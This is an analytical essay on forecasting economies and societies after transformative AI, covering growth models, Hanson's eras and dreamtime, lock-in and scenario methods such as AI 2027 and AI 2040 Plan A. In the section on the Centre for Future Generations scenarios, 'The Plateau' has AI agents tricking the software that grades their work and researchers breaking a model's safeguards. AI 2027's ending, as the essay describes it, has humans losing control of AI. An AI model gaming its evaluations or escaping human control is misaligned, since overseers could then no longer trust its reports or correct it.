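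Differences in saving would make inequality grow further. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and two families start with equal fortunes. One reinvests three-quarters of its income, so its fortune grows by 15% a year, while the other reinvests half, so its fortune grows by 10%. The first family is almost four times as rich as the second after 30 years and 85 times as rich after a century. At present, when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise, which limits the gap, but this would no longer happen under full automation.

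Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital could stop the spiral, and that countries would have to coordinate it. An investor who redirects new investment to a low-tax country would take around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax country if the return is 5% a year, but no more than a year if the return is 100%. Factories that don't need workers could also be built almost anywhere. The argument that one country would struggle to tax capital on its own is persuasive, but the spiral requires families to keep both their property and their saving habits for generations.

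### What the models leave out

Korinek and Suh give all wages and profits to one "representative" household, and the planner in *GATE* also maximizes the welfare of a single household. When wages collapse, that household loses nothing overall because it owns the machines. In a real society, millions of people who own no machines might vote for a dividend, strike or revolt. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep rising if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, but their model can't help predict whether voters would demand this.

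These models also leave out war, although bottlenecks could make an economy easier to damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that breaking one link of a chain can be very costly, and gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. The assumption of bottlenecks, which slows growth in these models, therefore also makes their results depend more on peace.

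In these models, machines are capital and have no aims of their own. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay objects that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital, because they will be better informed than human investors. This would transform society but leave the production formula, *Y* = *A*(*K* + *L*), unchanged, because the formula doesn't depend on who owns *K*.

Growth of *sA* − *d* doesn't require anyone to consume anything. It is fastest when *s* = 1, meaning that all output goes into building more machines. With *A* = 1 and *d* = 5%, the economy then grows by 95% a year while people consume nothing. GDP would still record this growth because it counts investment as well as consumption. Even if people did share in the growth, these models usually have only one final product, so a thousandfold rise in output means a thousand times as much of it. Real consumers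 would probably want things that don't exist yet, and statisticians would struggle to value those in today's dollars.

Economists can reply that a formal model makes each omission visible, which essays often fail to do. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) reports repeatedly losing track of Trammell and Patel's argument because it mixed the replacement of workers with depreciation, unequal returns, taxes and international coordination. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. The *GATE* paper lists its model's main omissions, and anyone can change the model's settings online.

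Readers can also add some of what the model leaves out. Suppose a citizens' dividend leads people to consume more, so that investment falls from 30% of output to 20%. With *A* = 1 and *d* = 5%, long-run growth drops from 25% to 15%. Supporters and opponents of the dividend can agree on this effect even if they disagree about whether the dividend is worth the slower growth.

This defence works well for assumptions that appear as adjustable numbers, such as the saving rate behind Korinek and Suh's 18%, but less well for assumptions built into a model's structure. Users of *GATE* can make the planner unsure whether full automation is possible, but enough computing power always achieves it in the model, according to a footnote. Jones and Tonetti instead run each simulation both with and without a small share of tasks that machines can never do, so readers can see how much of the growth explosion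 depends on automating the last few tasks.

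## What past transitions, competition and physical limits imply

Some forecasters look for a stable end state for societies, meaning a condition that many different paths lead to and that tends to last once reached. This avoids most of the trouble with predicting dates and growth paths, just as we can predict that a marble dropped in a bowl will settle at the bottom without tracing its route. But if a society approaches its end state slowly, a correct forecast of that state won't help anyone predict what the society will be like in the near term.

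### Eras of growth

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Robin Hanson divides the human past into eras of roughly steady growth. He uses population in place of output for foragers and early farmers.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | 60-fold |

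If a new era brought a similar speed-up, by a factor of 60 to 250 on Hanson's figures, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson himself gives a shorter range of a week to a month. If the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to the pace of growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break in the trend.

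Hanson's other versions differ more widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps starting within 50 years. Later that year, in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the data "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes the two conditions he attached in 2000: growth must really have come in separate modes, and the next transition must resemble the earlier ones.

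Even if both conditions hold, two past speed-ups are thin evidence about a third. If all three come independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the past two values, 60 and 250. The evidence on timing is just as thin. Hanson noted that the economy had already doubled more times in the industrial era than in the farming or foraging era, which would make a transition overdue, but only two completed eras are available for comparison.

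The first condition is doubtful too. Hanson found that a sum of four exponential curves fitted the data well, but so did a combination of three. Other researchers prefer a single curve that keeps accelerating, which has no separate eras and so can't be used to predict the next one. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller of long-run growth concedes that the ancient data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that Hanson has also complained about the population estimates from before 10,000 BC, though its overall conclusions don't seem to depend on them.

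Another problem is that the reference class includes only cases where growth sped up, so farming and industry are in it but writing, printing and computers are not. We can use it to get a rough idea of how large a change would be if AI started a new era, but not to show that AI will start one. Hanson relies on a separate economic argument for that. He argues that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaced labour would affect nearly everything, whereas a revolution in mining or transport would affect only a small part of the economy.

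Hanson observes that in past transitions, people who took up the new way of life soon dominated those who kept to the old one, but that the benefits spread more widely each time. Nearly all other human-like species died out after humans appeared, whereas many foragers became farmers, and much of Europe soon copied England's factories. If this trend continued, the gains from AI would spread more widely still. Hanson predicted the reverse for ems, because copies of a few people would do most of the work. He was probably right to trust the argument about copying over the trend, which is weak evidence because it rests on only three transitions.

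### Selection and the "dreamtime"

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ and pass on their traits, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Firms, religions and computer programs can meet these conditions as well as animals can.

Suppose one person in a million belongs to a group that grows 2% a year faster than everyone else. The ratio of members to non-members rises by 2% a year, and 1.02⁷⁰⁰ is about a million, so the group makes up half the population after some 700 years. With an advantage of 0.2%, it takes nearly 7,000 years. If 2% of its members leave each year, the group never reaches half, because Lewontin's second condition fails. Software could go through the same process much faster. A type of AI agent that grew 1% a day faster than its rivals would go from one in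 a million to half of the total in less than four years.

Hanson applies this reasoning to fertility in *This is the Dream Time*. People in rich countries have few children, but some groups have many, such as the Hutterites, an Anabaptist community in North America. Income per person has risen only because output has grown faster than population. Output can't grow quickly forever, so groups that keep having large families will eventually outgrow the economy, and income per person will fall to near subsistence. Hanson thinks these descendants will still be "basically happy".

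On this view, the present is a brief exception, a "dreamtime" in which people are rich enough to live long and well while acting on false beliefs and on values that don't help them reproduce. Our distant descendants would be more like foragers than like us, in that they would be poor, well adapted to a slowly changing world, and scattered among many separate cultures.

Hanson allows one exception, "strong central controls" on reproduction, which he thinks would have to cover nearly everyone. If only one country limits births, its share of the world's population shrinks. If a law has loopholes, the people who use them leave more descendants. The dreamtime argument is therefore a forecast that most future beings will live near subsistence unless people coordinate strongly enough to prevent it.

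One reader of the essay objected that rulers will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems, so some regions will be crowded and poor while others will not. This division could last if the restrictive regions can keep everyone else out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to think they could, at least in space, where huge distances make attacks require more resources and reduce the motive for them.

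In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that rivalry between states makes war ever more destructive, and that this, together with people's struggle for recognition, pushes the world through five stages to a single state with a monopoly on organised violence. Such a state could choose to regulate reproduction, which is Hanson's exception. Hanson also starts from rivals with no ruler above them but predicts the opposite end state. "Inevitable" is too strong a word, but Wendt's argument challenges the view that competition naturally leads to fragmentation.

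The approach to subsistence could also be very slow. Human populations take at least about 20 years to double, so they couldn't outgrow an economy expanding by 25% a year, as it does in some models of full automation. Humans therefore wouldn't fall to subsistence until growth slowed. Minds that can be copied could multiply much faster, which is why wages fall so early in the em scenario. In *Dreamtime drift*, written for the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson admits that he had thought little about how culture would change within the dreamtime, or how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. People born in the next few centuries might care more about those questions than about the end state.

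### Whether good values can compete

In July 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud and several colleagues held a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", meaning which societies could last once machines can do everything people do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, assumed that human labour will eventually lose out to machines. But he argued that human values might still survive, because a person could own a very competitive AI that earns money and spends it on what that person cares about.

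An arms race is one of two ways Carlsmith thinks competition could still ruin a good outcome. Both sides end up worse off than if they had kept smaller arsenals. Since both would prefer to stop, a credible agreement could end the race, and better technology may make such agreements easier.

An agreement wouldn't help against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A rival that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even for making paperclips, would find this a terrible waste. But it couldn't offer the locust a deal, because the locust is already doing what it likes best. The rival would have to copy the locust's wastefulness or fall behind. This is a counterexample to the "strategy-stealing assumption", AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the idea that agents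 with good values can do as well as anyone else by copying their competitors' methods.

The remedy would be to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to keep them weak. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because enforcement might require a tyranny, or the world might stagnate. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such control. He also doubts that a locust world would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious.

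In the question session, Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and strategy A can beat B, which beats C, which beats A. This may matter more for forecasting than the locusts, because if competition works this way, selection may keep a society cycling, with no stable end state to predict.

Political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how states compete. According to notes by Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, they argue that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition among societies therefore selects among institutions, and a technology that looks harmless can lower welfare if it gives harsher institutions an advantage. In a paper quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), MacInnes and colleagues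 write that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory".

Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The premises are modest, and the conclusion depends on how strong the selection is. Competition between states seems to affect policy. *Technological change and the international system* examines two centuries of data and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states. But ordinary people also became much healthier and richer over those centuries, partly because strong states needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Competition can reward a state for treating its citizens well as long as it needs them, so MacInnes's argument becomes worrying if AI removes that need.

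Selection among institutions can also be weak. *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (2021) models a society in which good behaviour spills over from groups with strong institutions to groups with weak ones, so the weak institutions look more successful than they are. The paper suggests that this happened in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, when states with strict rules on masks and vaccination probably protected their laxer neighbours. Such spillovers can slow or stop selection, and they could protect bad institutions as easily as good ones.

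Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied directly to MacInnes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can leave citizens' welfare intact under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

An invented game shows one way this could happen. Two states each score 3 points a year if both protect their citizens, and 1 point if both cut welfare to pay for weapons. A state that cuts alone scores 5, but its rival notices and cuts too from the next year on. Over five years, a state earns 15 points if both keep protecting their citizens and 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 if it cuts first, so neither has a reason to cut first. The rival's response is a version of tit-for-tat, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that such rules can spread by selection without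 a central authority, partly because they are simple.

The game also suggests that the peace would fail if a year's lead in AI allowed one state to conquer the other, because there would be no later years in which to lose points. Peace is also harder to keep with more states. If each state independently has a 95% chance of keeping its side of the bargain, two states will both keep it about 90% of the time, ten will all keep it about 60% of the time, and 190 will almost never all keep it. Patell's result is a counterexample to the claim that competition must erode welfare, but it covers a rather special world. Two dominant AI powers would be close to that world if neither could win outright and smaller states didn't matter.

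After the first workshop, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. At the second, in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more hopefully that many animals share values with humans, which suggests that evolution under competition tends to produce those values. This is some evidence against a future of pure locusts. However, animals evolved care and play while raising young in small groups, and software that copies itself has no young to raise. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of the third meeting, for May 2026 in Berkeley, returns to the question of whether any equilibria preserve human values that aren't competitive. The programme included Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future" and the economist Samuel Hammond on statecraft after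 AGI. The workshops have made the disagreement more precise but haven't produced an agreed end state.

### What physics rules out

Simple arithmetic supports Hanson's claim that output can't grow quickly forever. Something that grows at a rate *g* for *T* years multiplies by (1 + *g*)^*T*. Over a million years, growth of 0.7% a year, or about one doubling per century, gives a factor of roughly 10³⁰⁰⁰. At 2% a year, the factor is about 10⁸⁶⁰⁰. Hanson puts the number of atoms in the galaxy at 10⁷⁰, so even the slower rate would require each atom to provide 10²⁹³⁰ times the value of today's whole economy. He has also given the figure of 10³⁰⁰⁰ for growth at the last century's rates, but those were much faster than 0.7%. The true factor would therefore be larger, and his conclusion still holds.

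Growth reaches the limits long before the million years are over. The table assumes that energy use, now about 20 trillion watts, grows in proportion to output.

| Growth | Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | Output equals one present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% a year | after 4,400 years | after 23,000 years |
| 2% a year | after 1,500 years | after 8,100 years |
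| 25% a year | after 140 years | after 720 years |
| Doubling every month | after 4 years | after 19 years |

An economy might avoid the limits in the middle column by getting more value from each unit of energy. Hanson accepts this up to a point, but he expects useful inventions to run out eventually. He also doubts that creatures like humans could gain unlimited value from ever finer detail in a virtual world.

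Spreading into space doesn't sustain steady percentage growth for long either. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light for *t* years reaches a volume proportional to *t*³. The annual growth rate of that volume is about 3/*t*, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.003% after a hundred thousand. If the use of matter or energy grows by a steady percentage, it must eventually outgrow the volume the civilisation can reach.

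The speed of light also rules out some kinds of society. Hanson imagines a galaxy so distant that a reply takes a billion years, while fashions in music change every ten years. No common fashion could survive, and neither could a government that had to approve each local decision. A distant colony could still follow rules it had carried from the start.

These are very secure forecasts, but at present growth rates they rule out little about the next thousand years. An economy growing by 2% a year would be 400 million times larger by then and still within the Sun's energy supply. Physical limits would matter to people alive today only if growth accelerated enormously. If the em economy doubled every month, it would run short of sunlight within four years. This may be one reason to take seriously Hanson's guess that the em era might last only a year or two.

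### What physics allows

The engineer Eric Drexler instead used physics to show what is possible. He used the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of machines that nobody can build yet but whose behaviour we can predict from established science. Because the aim is to show that at least one design would work, the designer can choose a clumsy one with large safety margins. If a part is designed to be ten times stronger than it needs to be, it will still be strong enough if the estimate is off by a factor of five.

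In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that gives a rocket's gain in speed as *v* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *v* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass once the fuel is gone. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second, a rocket that starts about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes gains 9.4 kilometres a second, roughly enough to reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky could therefore know that space travel was possible half a century before anyone launched a satellite, but he couldn't have predicted from the equation that the Soviet Union would do it first, or why.

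Drexler's main subject was machinery built atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that atoms are too sticky and crowded for the manipulators Drexler had in mind. Their dispute illustrates a weakness of the method, which is that a safety margin covers errors in the quantities the designer has considered but not effects the designer has left out.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a mind of human ability to run on electricity costing a fifth of a cent an hour, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If competition drives wages down to the cost of running such machines, wages could fall far below what a person needs to buy food. Hardware would add to that cost, and we can't work out from physics how many years engineers will need to build such a machine.

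### Lock-in

Every institution so far has changed or ended. Rulers age, their successors want different things, and later generations reinterpret the founding texts. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change and make "lock-in" technically feasible, where an institution pursues the same goals for millions of years or more.

The first step is to store the goals without error. Suppose each bit of a digital record has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. If the institution keeps three independent copies and corrects them each year by majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a trillion per bit per year. With five copies, it is about one in 10¹⁷.

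People can come to interpret a perfectly preserved text differently, as they do with constitutions. But an institution run by AI systems could also store the minds that originally understood the text, and restart one from backup to ask how the text applies to a new case. It could also compare its officials with the originals and replace any whose aims had drifted. The institution would still have to survive attack and disaster. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of collapse would have to stay below about seven in ten million, which would probably require it to face no serious rivals.

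That condition is demanding, and Carlsmith questions whether anyone could foresee and suppress every internal conflict and every new source of competition. He also questions whether a world without further exploration or moral learning would be worth having. The feasibility argument also depends on AI systems reliably doing what the institution wants, because backing up a mind with the wrong aims would preserve the wrong aims.

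A stable end state lasts, and many different paths lead to it. Lock-in also lasts, but it can preserve whatever arrangements are in force when someone achieves it, so different paths can lead to different outcomes. One locked-in society might pay every citizen a dividend forever, while another might pay nothing. Lock-in would also allow Hanson's exception to hold, because the authority in control could keep fertility down and locusts out for as long as it lasted.

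Lock-in makes early choices more important. If selection always prevailed in the end, a bad law passed in 2040 would eventually be replaced by whatever spreads best. With lock-in, the law might still apply in the year 1,000,000. Lock-in also makes the distant future harder to predict from today, because small differences in who acts first, and in what they write down, can have permanent effects. Forecasting the next thousand years would be easy after lock-in, but before it a forecaster has to guess which government or company will come out ahead and what its leaders will want. That is closer to predicting borders than to predicting which country can build a bomb.

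## Writing and using scenarios

Scenario writers follow particular actors through particular decisions. They do this to explore which government or company will come out ahead and what its leaders will choose, because a forecaster can't work these out from a growth model or a physical limit. Some writers tell a single story, some list combinations of a few key variables, and others have people play the actors in a game.

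### A story told one period at a time

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of building better AI in 2027 and reach superintelligence within the year. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They report that they weren't aiming for any particular ending. In the one they reached, the United States and China keep racing and humans lose control of AI. They then added a second branch from roughly the same premises, in which development slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful ending. It is only relatively hopeful, since in 2026 the AI Futures Project summarized the predictions of *AI 2027* as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

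AI 2027 draws on extrapolated trends, about 25 role-played exercises, experience at OpenAI and comments from more than 100 people. Its writers tried to give specific numbers. For example, the fictional company OpenBrain uses 4 × 10²⁷ calculations to train Agent-1, 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4.

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. Most scenario writers say that they aren't predicting anything, but Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy. The year 2027 was the one they thought most likely for AGI, but their medians were later. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the group finished the scenario, and the other writers' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. The median can be later than the most likely year because the possible dates stretch far into the future. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and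 every later year a smaller one, might not reach a total of 50% until 2032.

AI 2027 calls it an impossible task to predict what happens once AI becomes superhuman. It compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war, except that superhuman AI would depart even further from past cases. It says the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to play through a war over Taiwan. The grades for 2025, which put real progress at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, cover a period before superhuman AI, so they test only the chapters that were easiest to predict.

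Writing one period at a time can also lead to an unlikely ending, because writers tend to pick a likely next event each time, and a chain of likely events can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the great powers race to build superintelligence and a 40% chance that they make a deal. After a race, there is a 55% chance that AI takes over and a 45% chance that humans stay in control and everyone gets a dividend. After a deal, everyone gets a dividend. A writer who takes the likelier branch each time will tell a story of race and takeover, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%, and will leave out the dividend, which has a probability of 67%.

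A second ending helps with this, because it shows readers at least one alternative outcome. But including two endings doesn't mean they are equally likely, and together they may still cover only a small part of what could happen. *AI 2027* does reliably show the reasoning that links one event to the next, and readers can then look for the link that seems weakest.

### Combining variables in a grid

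Morphological analysis is a systematic way to list alternative scenarios. The writer picks a few key variables, lists the possible values of each and forms every combination. The writer then strikes out combinations that contain an inconsistent pair of values and chooses a few varied ones from the rest to turn into stories.

A small example about household income has three variables. Either people still do most jobs or machines do nearly all of them. The machines belong to a few families, to most households or to the state. Most households live mainly on wages, on their own investments or on public payments. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations.

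Some pairs look inconsistent. Households can't live mainly on wages if machines do nearly all the jobs, which removes three combinations. They can't live mainly on investments if a few families own the machines, and probably can't if the state does. Each of these two pairs removes two more combinations, which leaves eleven.

| Who owns the machines | Main household income if people still do most jobs | Main household income if machines do nearly all jobs |
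|---|---|---|
| A few families | Wages, or public payments | Public payments |
| Most households | Wages, investments, or public payments | Investments, or public payments |
| The state | Wages, or public payments | Public payments |

A writer might choose the three outcomes in which machines do nearly all jobs, which differ in who owns the machines, and add one in which people still work for wages. The grid also includes cases that a storyteller could easily miss. In one, machines do nearly all jobs and most households own some of the machines but still live mainly on public payments, perhaps because their holdings are too small to live on.

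The result depends heavily on which combinations the writer strikes out. In the earlier example of houses that still need a human electrician, wages make up all income even though machines do 95% of the work. Anyone who finds that example convincing has to put back three combinations that were struck out because wages seemed implausible in a highly automated economy.

Counting combinations doesn't give probabilities either. Public payments are the main income in six of the eleven combinations, but that doesn't mean they have a six-in-eleven chance of being the main income. Splitting "the state" into national and local government would change the count without making any outcome more or less likely.

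The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method on a larger scale. Its staff began with 25 variables and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement to restrict AI development. The nine variables make 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

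The Centre lists four sets of values that it ruled out. For instance, it excluded an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, because neither government would then see AI as urgent enough. These exclusions leave 210 combinations. The staff grouped them into about ten storylines, took comments from 20 experts and ended up with five scenarios. The explicit rules cut the number of combinations by a factor of about 2.4, and the staff's judgment in grouping them cut it by a further factor of about 20.

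Some of the rules also remove more worlds than they seem to. One rules out worlds without an international agreement that have both a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all competitors, and a leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both. The rule therefore also removes every world in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year and no agreement exists.

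The Centre also left out worlds in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. Readers therefore can't infer from a future's absence from the set that it is implausible.

The choice of variables matters even more for anyone studying society. The Centre dropped job losses from its list of variables because they depend largely on what AI can do. It also dropped a public backlash and a widespread belief that AI is conscious, because these act mainly through other variables. Those choices are reasonable for a study of AI policy up to about 2032, but all three variables would be among the first to include in a study of life after transformative AI.

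*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the five stories: "The Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few developers control the best systems. In "The Plateau", developers run short of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that marks their work. One company then gambles on an enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, but by 2029 cheap AI is just another useful tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Researchers break its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

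In "The Plateau", one of the Centre's five scenarios, AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026 and investment has dried up. METR found that AI development at Anthropic had sped up by then, which counts against the scenario. But nobody can score it as a bad forecast, because the Centre chose not to give any of the five a probability. It wanted policymakers to think about each possibility instead of asking which was most likely. That choice is defensible for planning, but it leaves readers to estimate the probabilities themselves.

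### Playing the actors

In its first draft of "Arms Race", the Centre assumed that competition between governments would lead to acute conflict. Its outside experts thought states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the final version has both endings. A writer working alone can easily miss an alternative like this, because one person decides what both sides do.

In a role-played game, also called a tabletop exercise, a different person makes the decisions for each side. One might play the American president, another the head of an AI company and a third the Chinese leadership, while an umpire decides the results of each round. Suppose the president announces a pause in AI training. A storyteller might have the companies comply, but in a game the company's player may secretly move chips abroad, and the Chinese player may decide that the pause is a trick. Nobody has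 to think of these moves in advance, because each player has a reason to look for moves that help their own side.

The roughly 25 exercises that Kokotajlo and colleagues used are a documented example. Their results could be treated as statistics only if the games were independent. In that case, if the players never agreed to slow down in 25 games, one could be 95% confident that the chance of such an agreement was below about 11%, since 0.89²⁵ is roughly 5%.

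But this would only be the chance of an agreement in the game. Runs that share rules, and perhaps an umpire, also share any mistaken assumptions about how fast AI improves. Players know they will go home afterwards, so they may take risks a real president would avoid. And nobody at the table can play a superintelligence well, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have found its chess moves themselves. A game can show that people in a certain position, with certain information, found a move tempting, but it is poor evidence of how often real governments would make that move.

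### Plan A and the society it describes

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which several of the same people wrote for a different purpose. The group recommends the plan without expecting governments to adopt it, but presents the effects in the scenario as predictions of what would happen if they did. This makes *AI 2040* a normative scenario that contains a conditional forecast.

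Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions because the story requires it. Other countries have to behave believably, which includes cheating when they have a reason to.

Hamamoto goes through the yearly chapters. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. They pause new training, declare their AI chips and let in each other's inspectors. From 2030 they allow slower progress, with nearly all AI research open to the public. To discourage cheating, each country builds new data centres where the other could easily attack them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A role-played game could help judge whether an American president would accept this. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the two countries hold it at that level while researchers work on making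 it trustworthy. In 2040 they cautiously resume development towards superintelligence.

The economy grows by about 50% in 2032. AI systems and robots do about 20% of all work that year, measured by economic value, and about 85% in 2035. The American government sells permits for computing power and robots, and pays most of the proceeds to adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040, in 2025 dollars.

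People in most other countries receive far less from the American government, an average of $1,200 a year at first and $9,000 in 2035. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each* explains that China is not included because it is having a similar boom. An American adult gets 38 times as much as a recipient abroad in 2032 and 111 times as much in 2035. Hamamoto reports that the writers don't consider this fair and call it "a concession to political reality".

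Few Americans still have jobs. Hamamoto gives an employment rate of 52% in 2033 and 17% in 2038. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published a long interview with Kokotajlo, put the share with jobs at 8% by 2036–37, perhaps because they count a different group. In the interview, Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they need materially, with robots building enough good homes for everyone who wants one. He finds social life harder to predict. He thinks today's political factions would break up and people would fight over different issues. New ideologies, often responding to ideas that AI systems had discovered, would replace many of the old ones. Customs would change more slowly than technology, because humans would still think at human speed.

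In Alexander's account, trustworthy AI systems have the final say over things like nuclear weapons by about 2040, so that nobody can use them in a coup. Human politicians still run everyday policy.

Readers can check whether a conditional forecast is coherent even if its condition never comes true. For example, Rodriguez and Cox report that countries cap their growth at one doubling a year, so output can grow at most eightfold between 2032 and 2035. The dividend grows 22-fold in that time, so its share of output has to rise almost threefold. That is possible, because the share of work that machines do rises more than fourfold. Alexander gives other figures, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, which are much harder to reconcile with the cap. Output could at most quadruple in those two years, so the dividend's share of it would have to rise sixteenfold.

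The boldest part of the scenario is its economic growth. In the simple model of full automation, if society invests half its output and capital wears out at 5% a year, output doubles every year only if each unit of capital produces 2.1 units of output a year, compared with about 0.4 today. Machines would then have to produce their own value in less than six months. The writers have their own economic model but say they are uncertain about its figures. They are confident only that AI would transform the economy and make very large public funds possible.

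Plan A is a poor basis for predicting that Americans will receive a million dollars a year. Hamamoto reports that its writers give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and a nearly all-out race a 25–50% chance. (Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A or something like it.) Eli Lifland, one of the writers, estimates that an attempt at the plan would lead to a great future 42% of the time. Even if the chance of an attempt is 15%, the chance that governments try the plan and it leads to a great future is only about 6%.

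Plan A is unusual in describing in detail how to reach a society that its writers would welcome. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals, finds that most describe the eventual society but not the dangerous years before it, when it is still unsettled who will hold power.

The AI Futures Project also recommends a test called "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone who proposes a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible story of it succeeding. If they repeatedly can't make the story plausible, the policy is probably weaker than it seemed. The test is a good way to find flaws, but a finished story is weaker evidence that a policy would work, because the writer can always add another helpful event. In Plan A, for instance, much of the political will to solve difficult problems comes from AI advisers whose forecasts voters and politicians learn to trust.

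### How detail misleads

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. The chance that *A* and *B* both happen is the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A*, and the second factor can't be more than 1. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

People tend to find a story easier to believe as details are added, even though each detail makes it less likely, because the details answer questions that a doubtful reader might have asked. Psychologists call it the "conjunction fallacy" when someone judges a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts. Good writing probably makes the problem worse, since a vivid scene can hold a reader's attention without being evidence that it will happen. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a more engaging style, and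 his co-authors credit him with the fun parts.

However, the 11% is the chance that every step comes true, which few readers care about. Suppose the story ends with a public dividend, and the dividend would also arrive in half the cases where at least one step fails. Its total chance is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.5, or about 55%. Pointing out that *AI 2027* has many steps shows that its exact course of events is improbable, but not that its endings are. To show that the endings are improbable, a critic would have to argue that most other paths lead somewhere else.

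In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes testing how working through scenarios affects experts' judgment. He asked political experts to imagine a range of futures for Canada, including ways it might break up, and for the Japanese economy. According to the summary in *Mind Wide Open*, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should, but afterwards those for Canada added up to 158% on average.

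An invented example shows how this can happen. An expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays united, 15% that only Quebec leaves, 10% that the country breaks up further and 5% for anything else. She then thinks through how Quebec might secede, how the Atlantic provinces would cope and whether Alberta might turn to the United States. Each path now seems seriously possible to her, so she raises the last three figures to 40%, 30% and 23%. But she still feels fairly sure that Canada will hold together and lowers the first figure only to 65%, so her probabilities now add up to 158%.

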